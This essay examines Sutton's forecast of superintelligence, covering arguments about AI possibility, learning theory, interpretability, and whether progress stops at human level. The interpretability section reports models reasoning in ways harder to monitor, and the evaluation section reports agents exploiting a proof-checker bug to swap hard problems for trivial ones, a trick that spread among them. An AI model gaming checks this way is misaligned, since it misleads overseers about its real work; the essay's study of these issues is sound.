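These successes come from fields where a computer can check the work, and Sutton had set mathematics aside as a special case from the start. They are much weaker evidence that language models can run a laboratory for a year or learn an unfamiliar job. Language models have barely begun to learn from use. Javed named two models from the programming company Cursor whose weights change in response to use, but the company pools data from many users and updates the model in batches, so users can't each teach a separate copy.

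Sutton's main prediction, that systems trained on experience alone will overtake language models, remains untested because no one has built a general system of that kind at scale. The results so far fit Patel's account better, since reinforcement learning has produced its most impressive results in models already trained on human text. But we would see the same thing at this stage if Sutton were right, because according to the bitter lesson, methods that use human knowledge can lead for years.

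The forecast that superintelligence will come if research continues could hold whether language models are the general method or a detour. If they stall and something like OaK succeeds, that would be another example of the bitter lesson, and researchers would have found what was missing. If Marcus's hybrids succeed instead, that would be evidence against the bitter lesson but not against the forecast. Only the failure of all these approaches over a long period would count seriously against the forecast, which makes it hard to refute.

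The choice of method matters much more for dates. Someone who expects language models to be enough can extrapolate from their past progress, but a method that nobody has invented yet has no past progress to extrapolate from. A new method could also arrive late and then spread quickly. If Oak Lab's agent really did run on 20 watts, a shortage of chips or electricity would do little to slow its spread.

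## Whether researchers will understand intelligence, and whether they need to

The second step of Sutton's argument is that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works. That could mean building a system that works, predicting what it will do, or explaining why it works, and researchers often achieve one of these without the others.

People can build, predict or explain something without being able to do all three. Engineers built steam engines for more than a century before physicists had a theory of heat that explained them. Sailors used tables to predict the tides long before Newton explained them by gravity. Astronomers can explain why stars shine, though nobody can build one. Developers of language models can build them and can often predict their loss from a scaling law, but they can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can only partly explain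 how it does it. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* compares neural networks to plants that people grow rather than bridges that they construct.

### Designed minds and learned minds

Sutton expects people to understand the intelligent machines they design. He told Patel that the world is moving from an age of replication to an age of design. People already make new intelligent beings by having children, but they don't understand how a child's intelligence works. A designed mind would be "intelligence that we do understand how it works", so people could change it in more ways and at different speeds.

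This seems to conflict with his 2019 advice to let learning find the contents of minds. Developers write a network's training procedure, but not what it learns. They are like parents, who can teach a child to speak without knowing how the brain stores a language.

The two positions are consistent if "how intelligence works" means only the process of discovery. Sutton warned in 2019 that this process is harder to see once people build their own discoveries into a system. On that reading, researchers could understand a short learning program without being able to follow what it had learned, much as biologists understand natural selection without knowing why a particular beetle has its spots.

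But this kind of understanding provides less control than Sutton promises. Someone who knows only the training procedure can change the data, the rewards or the code, train again and see what happens. To remove one unwanted behavior without changing anything else, they would also need to know how the network produces that behavior and what else depends on the same weights.

### Chalmers's arguments that human-level AI is possible

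Before asking whether researchers will understand intelligence, we can ask whether machines can have it at all. Chalmers gives two arguments that they can. The emulation argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that interact according to laws.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves.
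3. If people emulate it, there will be human-level AI.

Chalmers concludes that human-level AI will arrive "before long", meaning within centuries, unless something prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision not to build it.

The first premise is the strongest. Every other organ appears to be a machine in this sense. To deny that the brain is one too, someone would have to hold that a nonphysical process changes what the brain does, and that people could not reproduce that process. Chalmers is sympathetic to the idea that consciousness is nonphysical, but sees little evidence that it affects behavior in a way nobody could emulate. He does not consider the question completely settled.

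The second premise is much less certain. Chalmers supports it by saying that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as we like, and that biology keeps improving. But neither point establishes how much detail an emulation needs or how anyone would measure it in a living brain. In 2024, scientists published a wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, or about 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what determines how neurons behave. Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm with 302 neurons in 1986, and nearly forty years later no simulation reproduced everything the worm does.

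Philosophers have also challenged the third premise. John Searle and Ned Block argued that a machine could behave exactly like a person and still lack understanding or a mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence only by behavior. That behavioral measure is enough for Sutton's forecast, since a machine that does better research than any group of experts will have the same effect on the world whether or not it is conscious.

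Even if all three premises are true, the argument doesn't support step two. Emulation is a way to copy intelligence without understanding it, just as someone can copy a book in a language they can't read.

Chalmers's other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it much faster.

Our own existence shows that human-level intelligence is possible, but it is weak evidence of how hard intelligence is to produce, because we could only find ourselves on a planet where it had evolved. Even if it evolved on only one suitable planet in a trillion, everyone who wondered how hard it was to produce would live on one of those planets. Octopuses are better evidence because their ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, and we would be here even if octopuses had never become clever. Their problem-solving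 suggests that evolution can get part of the way to human intelligence without extraordinary luck.

Repeating evolution could also take far too much computation. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that all nervous systems in evolutionary history performed around 10⁴¹ operations. That is nearly 80 trillion times the estimated training compute of a recent leading model. Engineers would need large shortcuts. They have some, because evolution selected for survival and reproduction rather than intelligence, and each generation had to grow up before it could reproduce.

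A reviewer on the philosophy blog Rationally Speaking (2009) attacked an early talk in which Chalmers proposed evolving AI in a virtual world. The reviewer said Chalmers confused natural selection, artificial selection and simulated evolution, and argued that speed could not be what was missing, because computers had become fast without becoming intelligent. In the published paper, Chalmers largely agreed with the point about speed. He called software the biggest bottleneck and said nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised if it arrived by 2040.

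The two arguments make a good case that human-level AI is possible in principle, but they give much weaker support for expecting it within a particular period.

### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem Kurt Gödel had proved thirty years earlier shows that minds are not machines. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a computer could apply. For any such system S that can express basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "S cannot prove G". If S proved G, it would contradict itself. So if S is consistent, it can't prove G, which means G is true.

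Lucas argued that any computer that does mathematics corresponds to some such system, so there is always a truth it can't prove but a person can see. He concluded that no computer can be equivalent to a human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose extended the argument and proposed that the brain uses quantum processes that no computer can calculate.

People can see only that if S is consistent, then G is true, and S can usually prove that conditional statement too. To go further than S, a person has to know that S is consistent. If S were a complete description of someone's own mathematical thinking, it would be enormously complicated, and they would have no way to check whether it was consistent. People also sometimes believe contradictory things, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to them.

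The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave another reply in 1962, applying Lucas's argument to Lucas himself. Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." This limits what Lucas can say, but it doesn't make him less intelligent than everyone else.

Chalmers argues that if the brain uses special quantum processes, engineers might build machines that use them too. Penrose's argument would then rule out human-level AI on ordinary computers, but not on those machines.

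Gödel's theorem also has little to do with the mathematics people want done. It limits every fixed system, but a machine within those limits can still prove theorems that no person has proved. In the clearest example, thezvi's *AI #196* reports that Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

### Skill, context and complex systems

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human skill doesn't consist of following rules. A good driver who sees a ball roll into the street slows down because a child may follow, without consulting a list of facts to decide whether the ball matters. A programmer could write a rule for balls, but would then need more rules for when to ignore it, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought that people avoid this problem because they have bodies, needs and a lifetime of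 practice in the world.

This was a powerful criticism of AI at the time, and Sutton partly agrees with it, since he and Dreyfus both think that people can't write down the contents of a mind. But the criticism applies only to machines that follow hand-written rules. Chalmers points out that Dreyfus's view leaves room for neural networks, which acquire skills without explicit rules. AlphaGo's network, for example, learned to pick out promising moves that nobody could have specified in advance.

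Dreyfus later doubted that neural networks would generalize as people do unless they had bodies and needs like ours. He may be right, but a machine can match human performance without making the same generalizations or mistakes. His argument is stronger for physical work than for mathematics or programming, where systems without bodies already do expert work.

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that the brain is a complex system whose parts and behavior keep changing with its surroundings, and that no mathematical model can predict such a system well enough to emulate it. Since computers can only run mathematical models, they conclude that human-level AI is impossible. They also argue that past data can't prepare a machine for situations such as open conversation, where what counts as a good answer keeps changing.

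This argument treats predicting a system and reproducing its abilities as the same thing. They differ even for a simple rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). An error in the starting value doubles at each step on average, so an error of one part in a million makes the prediction useless after about 20 steps. Yet from almost any starting value, x is below 0.25 on one third of steps in the long run. A simulation with a slightly wrong starting value will therefore still reproduce how often x falls in each range, even though it gets the individual values wrong.

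An emulated brain similarly wouldn't need to have the same thoughts as the original at the same moments, only to think equally well. AI developers also don't have to emulate brains, any more than aircraft designers had to emulate birds. Landgrebe and Smith's doubts about conversation look much weaker now that more than a billion people use AI, often by talking to language models. Their objection about changing situations does apply to models that stop learning at release, but Sutton and others are trying to fix that weakness with continual learning.

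### A proof that learning to behave like people is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that thinking may be a form of computation. They therefore agree that human-level AI is possible in principle. But they present a proof that machine learning can't produce it in practice, and conclude that it is extraordinarily unlikely within the next few decades.

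They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many error-free examples as she likes of what people do in different situations, and can use any existing or future learning method. She must find a program, no longer than some limit, that chooses humanly plausible behavior noticeably more often than random guessing would. The advantage may be small. If describing a situation takes n symbols, for example, 1/n² would be enough.

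The proof shows that a fast method for this task would also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, someone receives strings of n bits, each labeled 0 or 1, and is promised that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does meaningfully better than a coin toss. They must decide which is true. A fast learning method would settle it, because they could run the method on some examples and test whether the resulting program beats a coin toss on new ones.

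The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this kind of problem is NP-hard. A fast method for it would therefore give fast methods for thousands of other problems. Most computer scientists believe those problems have no fast methods, and if they are right, Dr. Ingenia has no fast method either.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in what the proof assumes about the data. The proof works only if the learning method has to succeed on every set of examples that a computer could efficiently generate, including deliberately difficult ones. Suppose a cipher with a secret 100-bit key produces the labels. A short program containing the key can predict them perfectly, but finding the key by trying every possibility could take about 10³⁰ attempts. Dr. Ingenia only needs a method that works on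 human behavior, which is highly structured. Records of people playing chess, for instance, contain almost no illegal moves.

Guerzhoy shows that something must be wrong with the proof by replacing human behavior with the photographs and labels of ImageNet. The rest of the proof stays the same, so it would also show that no machine can learn to classify those photographs, although AlexNet learned to do so in 2012, or even to tell bright images from dark ones. The proof establishes only that no fast method learns everything, which computer scientists already knew.

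One might try to repair the proof by noting that people can carry out algorithms, including ciphers, so some human behavior is as hard to learn as the worst case. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited memory and usually write down their intermediate steps, and that data containing those steps is easier to learn from. If the examples leave out a secret key, nobody can learn to predict the coded messages, but this has no bearing on whether a machine can think. A valid proof would need an exact mathematical description of human behavior, and would have to account for inductive biases, since a method that fails on arbitrary data may work on the data people produce.

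Guerzhoy claims only to have shown that the proof doesn't rule out the task being feasible. The record of language models is better evidence that it is feasible, at least for text. Chinchilla's loss of about 1.94 means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 14 percent. A random choice among 32,000 tokens would be right about 0.003 percent of the time. Predicting text is only one part of human behavior, and van Rooij and colleagues expect performance to stop improving as situations become more complex. But their theorem implies that even a small improvement over chance is intractable, and language models did better than chance long ago. The theorem also concerns learning to act like people from examples, so it wouldn't apply to a system like the one Sutton wants, which would learn from its own experience.

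### How much theory exists: the Legg–Hutter measure and AIXI

If human-level AI is possible, a full theory of intelligence would tell us what it is, how to get it and what it costs. Researchers have a precise answer to the first of these, though not one that everybody accepts. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. Their formula is

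intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) × V

The sum covers every environment that a computer program could generate. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments count more than complicated ones. V is the total reward the agent earns in that environment on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose there are only two environments, with programs of 3 and 10 bits. Agent A earns 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complicated one, and agent B does the reverse. Then

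A = 0.9/8 + 0.1/1,024 ≈ 0.113

B = 0.1/8 + 0.9/1,024 ≈ 0.013

By this formula, A is more than eight times as intelligent. That result is questionable if the complicated environment is a hospital and the simple one is a guessing game. The ranking also depends on the programming language used to measure program length. If switching languages shortens an environment's program by 10 bits, the environment's weight increases 1,024-fold.

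AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the agent that gets the highest possible score on this measure when both use the same language. At each moment it would do the following:

1. List every program that might be generating its environment.
2. Discard any program that doesn't reproduce everything the agent has observed so far.
3. Give each remaining program a weight of 2^(−length).
4. Work out the expected reward of every course of action, averaging over the weighted programs.
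5. Take the first action of the best course, then start again with the new observation.

Suppose AIXI has watched a lamp switch on and off every second. A 20-bit program makes the lamp alternate forever, and a 30-bit program makes it alternate until midnight and then stay dark. Both fit the observations, but AIXI gives the shorter one 1,024 times the weight. If these were the only two programs, AIXI would be 99.9 percent confident that the lamp will keep alternating. This weighting is a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations.

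No computer can run AIXI, because some of the programs on the list never finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of them. AIXI could therefore wait forever for an output. Hutter also described a version that runs only programs up to a fixed length and stops each one after a fixed time. With a limit of 100 bits, about as much as 12 typed characters, there are around 10³⁰ programs. A machine that tested a billion billion programs a second would need about 40,000 years for each decision. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built an approximation that uses a much narrower class of programs. It learned to play tic-tac-toe and a simplified Pac-Man.

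AIXI makes Sutton's claim about general methods more precise. It consists entirely of learning (steps 2 and 3) and search (step 4), with no knowledge of any particular domain. With unlimited computation, those two methods would be enough to produce an extremely capable agent. But Hutter and Jan Leike showed in 2015 that a badly chosen programming language can make AIXI behave foolishly for as long as it exists.

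Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, describe this ideal endpoint of machine intelligence as "theoretically well understood". But AIXI explains very little about working systems, all of which have limited computation. It doesn't explain why repeated small changes to a transformer's weights produce something that can write programs, or predict which abilities will appear at a given scale.

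AI has no formula for how much intelligence a given amount of computation can produce. Engineers have a comparable formula for how much work a steam engine can produce from heat. It comes from Sadi Carnot's 1824 theory of an ideal engine, which nobody can build but which sets a limit for real ones. If steam enters at 450 kelvin and leaves at 300, no engine can turn more than one third of its heat into work. Scaling laws come closest to such a formula for AI, but researchers fit them to experiments rather than derive them from a theory, and they predict loss, not ability.

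### How far interpretability has come

Another way to understand intelligence is to take a working system apart. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's weights and internal activity to explain how it produces its outputs. Researchers have an advantage over brain scientists because they can record every number in the network and repeat any experiment exactly, but it is hard to find out what the numbers mean.

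Interpretability researchers first hoped that each neuron, or unit, in a network would stand for one concept. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a history from September 2026, explains why many of them gave up on this idea. Individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, so researchers concluded that networks represent concepts with combinations of neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 together might mean "cat", while neurons 1 and 3 mean "chair" and neurons 2 and 3 mean "bread". Ten thousand neurons form about 50 million pairs, so a network could represent far more concepts than it has neurons.

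In 2023 researchers began to find such combinations with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that learn to describe a model's activity as a few "features" from a very long list. In a toy model with 512 neurons, one feature seemed to represent God. The method worked less well on full-sized models. Different teams got different lists of features from the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any text that expressed awe, or to text with no apparent connection to either. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, the features generally worked no better than simpler methods.

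In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had changed direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Lewis Smith, describes the team's move over the previous year from reverse-engineering whole networks to working on safety problems where it could measure progress. The team's leader, Nanda (2025), supported the change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with an example from Anthropic. Researchers there wanted to study a Claude model's awareness that it was being tested, and they got better results by directly adjusting the model's internal activity than by using more complex methods.

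Two results from 2026 suggest that researchers may have given up on single neurons too soon. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that explaining a language model's behavior takes about as few neurons as autoencoder features. They used this to trace how the model computes its outputs, with no second network in between. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further. In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, he estimated that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" have one main job. (A pole is a neuron's activity in one direction, above or below zero.)

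Some people at OpenAI called this a historic breakthrough, while several interpretability researchers were much less impressed. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* calls the work important but warns that the 90 percent isn't directly comparable with an earlier figure of 1.7 percent, so interpretability did not suddenly improve by that much.

Even if the estimate is right, knowing what each part does is only a first step. Suppose a calculation passes through 20 neurons, and each has a 90 percent chance of having one clear function. If the chances are independent, all 20 will have one only about 12 percent of the time. Even a complete account of one model's neurons wouldn't explain why training produced them or which ones a larger model would have.

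Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain neural networks fully. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that the team now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. A full explanation had proved difficult, while methods that translate a model's internal activity into text were making progress. Anthropic already uses such methods to monitor its models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

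Another reason Lindsey gives is that developers have relied heavily on reading models' written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. As models have become more capable, they have therefore become harder to understand in this respect.

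### Whether understanding has to come first

People don't need a full explanation of intelligence to build it. Evolution produced human intelligence with no understanding involved. The companies with the best AI systems have well-funded teams that can't fully explain how those systems work, yet the systems have kept improving.

Developers do need a more limited kind of understanding. People had to invent the transformer and temporal-difference learning, and they had reasons to expect each to work. Explaining a failure can also lead directly to a repair, as it did when Dohare and colleagues found dormant units in networks that had stopped learning. If continual learning still lacks a key idea, a better theory might help researchers find it sooner. But they could also find it by trial and error, as long as they can tell whether a change has helped.

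Understanding often comes later, because a working machine gives people something to study. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a small example. According to thezvi, the first version ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, the language of a proof checker, and Anthropic then used Claude to reduce it to 76,000. At ten seconds a line, reading the long version without a break would take five and a half years, and the short one about nine days. AI systems may speed up interpretability in the same way, but explanations may still not catch up, because developers release new models faster than anyone can explain the old ones.

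Step two is therefore stronger than Sutton's forecast requires. To reach superintelligence, researchers only need to find methods that produce intelligence, and they are considerably more likely to do that than to explain it fully. Sutton's claim about design, however, does depend on an explanation. Without one, the builders of a superintelligence would know how they had trained it but not how it thinks, and would be in much the same position as the parents in his example.

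## Whether progress stops at human level

The third step in Sutton's argument is that researchers will not stop at human-level intelligence. This would be false if machines' abilities leveled off near our own, even if nobody chose to stop. That is a reasonable worry, because language models learn mostly from human writing, and much of their later training depends on problems people can set and answers people can judge.

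### Google DeepMind's "no human ceiling" argument

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for making advanced AI safe. The plan assumes that AI will keep improving at a task after it matches the most capable person. They support this assumption with three claims:

1. AI has already clearly outperformed people at several tasks, including chess, Go, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and predicting the shapes of proteins.
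2. AI systems are becoming more general. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas OpenAI's o1, from 2024, did well in competitive programming and also beat people with PhDs on a test of graduate-level science.
3. There seems to be no principled argument that progress must stop at the level of the most capable people. Shah and colleagues looked for one and did not find it.

Chess provides the clearest numbers. The best engine had an Elo rating of 3,643 in 2024, and the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in 2014. The difference is 761 points, which gives the engine an expected score of

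1 / (1 + 10^(−761/400)) ≈ 0.988

or 98.8 percent, counting a draw as half a win. If Carlsen never won, he would draw about one game in 40. The figure is rough, because engines earn their ratings against other engines and people earn theirs against other people.

Chess programs kept improving after they passed the best human players. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* suggests why, arguing that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards and that people are bad at it. On this view, the human level in chess is just the point one species happened to reach, so there is no reason to expect a machine to get stuck there.

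The third claim is the weakest, since failing to find an argument doesn't prove that none exists. Shah and colleagues call their evidence for it "somewhat anecdotal". The other two claims were also inconclusive in 2025, because the clearly superhuman systems were narrow and the general ones were still worse than experts at many tasks. This uncertainty matters more for Sutton's forecast that superhuman AI will happen than for a safety plan, which only has to treat it as a serious possibility. A superintelligence would also have to beat a large group of experts, which is much harder than beating the best individual at a task.

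### What digital minds can do that brains can't

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, partly because digital systems have advantages that grow as computers improve:

- **Speed.** A language model can read several books in seconds, and faster chips let it think faster.
- **Memory.** A model can memorize large parts of the internet and work with far more information at once than a person can.
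- **Copying.** Software can duplicate a trained system exactly, including everything it has learned. A new human expert takes decades to train.
- **Shared experience.** Identical copies can pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights. People have to put their experience into words, which loses most of it.
- **Moving between machines.** A system can transfer to better hardware, or stop and restart years later.

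Brains have advantages too, such as very low energy use. But brains are not getting faster, so the balance shifts toward machines over time.

With these advantages, a human-level system might exceed one human without becoming any cleverer. If a company ran 1,000 copies, each working at ten times human speed, they would do as much work in one day as a person does in 10,000 working days, or about 40 years. Running copies should also get cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that even if spending on chips stopped growing, the computing cost of a fixed task would fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years.

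Genewein and colleagues find it hard to see how millions or billions of very fast copies of a human-level AI could fall short of superintelligence. But they define human-level AI by the median person, and a million median people would not make up a research field. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a game of chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote with advice from several strong young players. Extra people help most when a job divides into separate parts or when each person knows something different, but exact copies all know the same things. Genewein and colleagues accept that it is an open question how much a group of copies would gain.

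Comparing the copies to median people may underestimate them, though, because the first system to reach the median level at everything will be far above that level at many things. Its copies would be more like a large team of mathematicians and programmers who are unremarkable at other work.

### How a student can surpass its teachers

A system that perfectly imitated people would seem unable to outperform them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this by training small transformers on the written records of games from Lichess, a free chess website. They trained one model only on games between players rated up to 1,000, and others on games with limits of 1,300 and 1,500. The models learned to predict the next character of the record, without being given the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings.

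The researchers then rated each model by its results in 300 games against weakened versions of Stockfish. The models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached about 1,500, but only at a low temperature. Temperature controls how often a model chooses a move other than the one it gives the highest probability.

Suppose 40 percent of players find the best move in a position, while the rest split evenly among six blunders. A model that copies these frequencies plays the best move 40 percent of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, which raises the figure to 73 percent. Near a temperature of zero, the model always plays the best move, which amounts to a vote among all the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues prove that without lowering the temperature, a perfect imitator can't beat its best teacher, provided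 every teacher contributes equally, because its average result is the average of theirs.

Voting only removes mistakes that differ from one teacher to another. If 60 percent of players fall into the same trap, a model sampled at low temperature will fall into it every time. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in its training games.

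Averaging can also combine the knowledge of specialists. Zhang and colleagues show that if each teacher is expert in a different part of a subject and guesses elsewhere, a model trained on all of them can outperform each one. But a rating of 1,500 is ordinary on Lichess, and a vote among teachers can't select a move that none of them plays. Averaging therefore explains how a model can beat mediocre teachers, but it doesn't take a model beyond the best human ideas.

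Search can take AI past human level because it tries possibilities that no teacher has considered. A program generates many candidates, keeps the best and trains on them, so its next candidates are better. AlphaZero improved this way without human games. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers applies a similar idea to language models, which try each problem several times and learn from the attempts a checker accepts.

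### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches language models anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt per problem. When each had tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then solved more problems. On the Minerva mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

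Lucky guesses could have explained this, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems. In one test, the original model solved 25 problems on which it was right less than 5 percent of the time. For 24 of them, at least one solution used valid reasoning.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally, and that the original model sets the limit. For example, a model might solve each of two problems, A and B, on 5 percent of attempts. If training raises the success rate on A to 90 percent but reduces it on B to zero, the average score on one attempt rises from 5 to 45 percent. Yet with 128 attempts, the original model almost certainly solves both problems at least once, while the trained model solves only A. Unlike reinforcement learning, training on solutions from a stronger model did add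 new abilities.

The usual training method suggests a reason for this limit, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and the training program gives each attempt an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

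Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9 and each failure's is about −0.26. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from problems just beyond its reach.

Partial credit is one way around this. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a programming language based on a 2010 computer game about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen it before. A model with 4 billion weights failed every problem in one family, even with 128 attempts at each, and ordinary reinforcement learning did not help. The researchers then rewarded programs for each test they passed, and the model began to produce occasional complete solutions. After that they rewarded only complete solutions. The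 success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 training steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100 percent.

In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues found problems that a model could barely solve or couldn't solve in 256 attempts, showed it a teacher's solutions to 20 of them as hints, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. These models got past their own limits with a teacher's help, so the result doesn't show how the best existing model could improve.

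Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the conflicting results depend on what a model can do before reinforcement learning starts. If the model sometimes solves a problem, the training makes it reliable. If it has every skill the problem needs but never puts them together, it can learn to combine them only once complete solutions start to appear. If it lacks some of the skills, it needs other training first. In Qu's tests on three small models, some could perform every step but learned nothing because they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples was enough for them to start learning.

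*Select and Improve* (2026) found the same thing in algebra. After seeing examples that combined two subproblems, a model learned through reinforcement learning to combine three to five. Without such examples, it made no progress, even though it could solve each subproblem on its own.

Models also have trouble applying what they learn to problems that need a different idea. Sun and colleagues' models handled harder versions and new combinations of familiar tasks, but mostly failed when a problem needed an unfamiliar approach. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69 percent on the mathematical skills they had practiced but close to zero on problems that needed a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports only small gains when models that had learned to organize data along one dimension had to organize it along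 two.

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion weights and little training by the standards of the leading companies, so they may understate what reinforcement learning can do. Making old skills more reliable can also matter more than it sounds, because a single wrong step is enough to ruin a long proof, and a correct proof is useful whether or not producing it counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that reinforcement learning builds long chains of reasoning that the original model did not have.

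### Can AI form new concepts?

Reliable steps are not enough if progress requires ideas that nobody has had. Genewein and colleagues discuss a hypothesis from their co-author Alexander Lerchner, which they call the abstraction barrier. Models get concepts such as force ready-made from human writing, and may be unable to form new ones from raw observations. They consider a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only pre-Newtonian science. They think it very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity, since it would have no calculus and no theory of gravity or electromagnetism to build on.

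No single person of that time could have done it either. Getting from Newton to Einstein took more than two centuries and a great many observations. A fairer test would compare a scientific community with a large group of models that can run experiments and remember the results. Genewein and colleagues accept that such a group might become superintelligent even if each member stayed at the human level. But if the group has to test new concepts against the physical world, it could advance no faster than its experiments.

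There is some evidence from mathematics, which doesn't need physical experiments. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. A week later, human researchers adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture. The AI had produced a method that people could use, which is more than recombining known facts to get one answer, but much less than inventing calculus.

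### Who can judge superhuman work?

Training requires a way to tell better work from worse. If people are the judges, a system may stop improving once its work is too good for them to rank, or it may learn to impress them instead of doing better work. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine would be better than any person at every intellectual activity, including judging, so people could not reliably grade its work.

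Automatic judges also have weaknesses. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and finally staged a boycott, but they could not stop the others.

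This is the most plausible reason to expect a plateau, because it explains why one would occur near the human level. The plateau would probably be somewhat above that level, since people can often recognize a good solution that they could not have found. AI can also help with the judging, and systems can compete with one another, as AlphaZero's copies did. Developers can also reward open-ended results such as scientific progress, but these arrive slowly and depend on many other things. None of these methods has yet produced a reliable test of general ability above the human level.

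### Limits that apply to any intelligence

Some problems are intractable, meaning that the computation they need grows too fast to be practical as they get bigger. A salesman who has to visit 20 cities and return home has about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes, and no known method finds the shortest one quickly for every map. But intractability describes the worst case, and in 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest. A superintelligence will never play provably perfect chess, as Genewein and colleagues point out, but it could beat everyone without playing perfectly.

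Chance sets a different kind of limit. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, even the most intelligent forecaster can't predict its flips correctly more than 60 percent of the time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think humans may already be close to the best possible performance at both tasks.

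Nobody knows how close people are to the limit in most fields, and a small advantage can matter a lot when it applies many times. Someone who wins 51 percent of even-money bets has about a 98 percent chance of being ahead after 10,000 of them. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor identify a real difference between chess and much of the work people do. Chess left a great deal of room to improve on the best human players.

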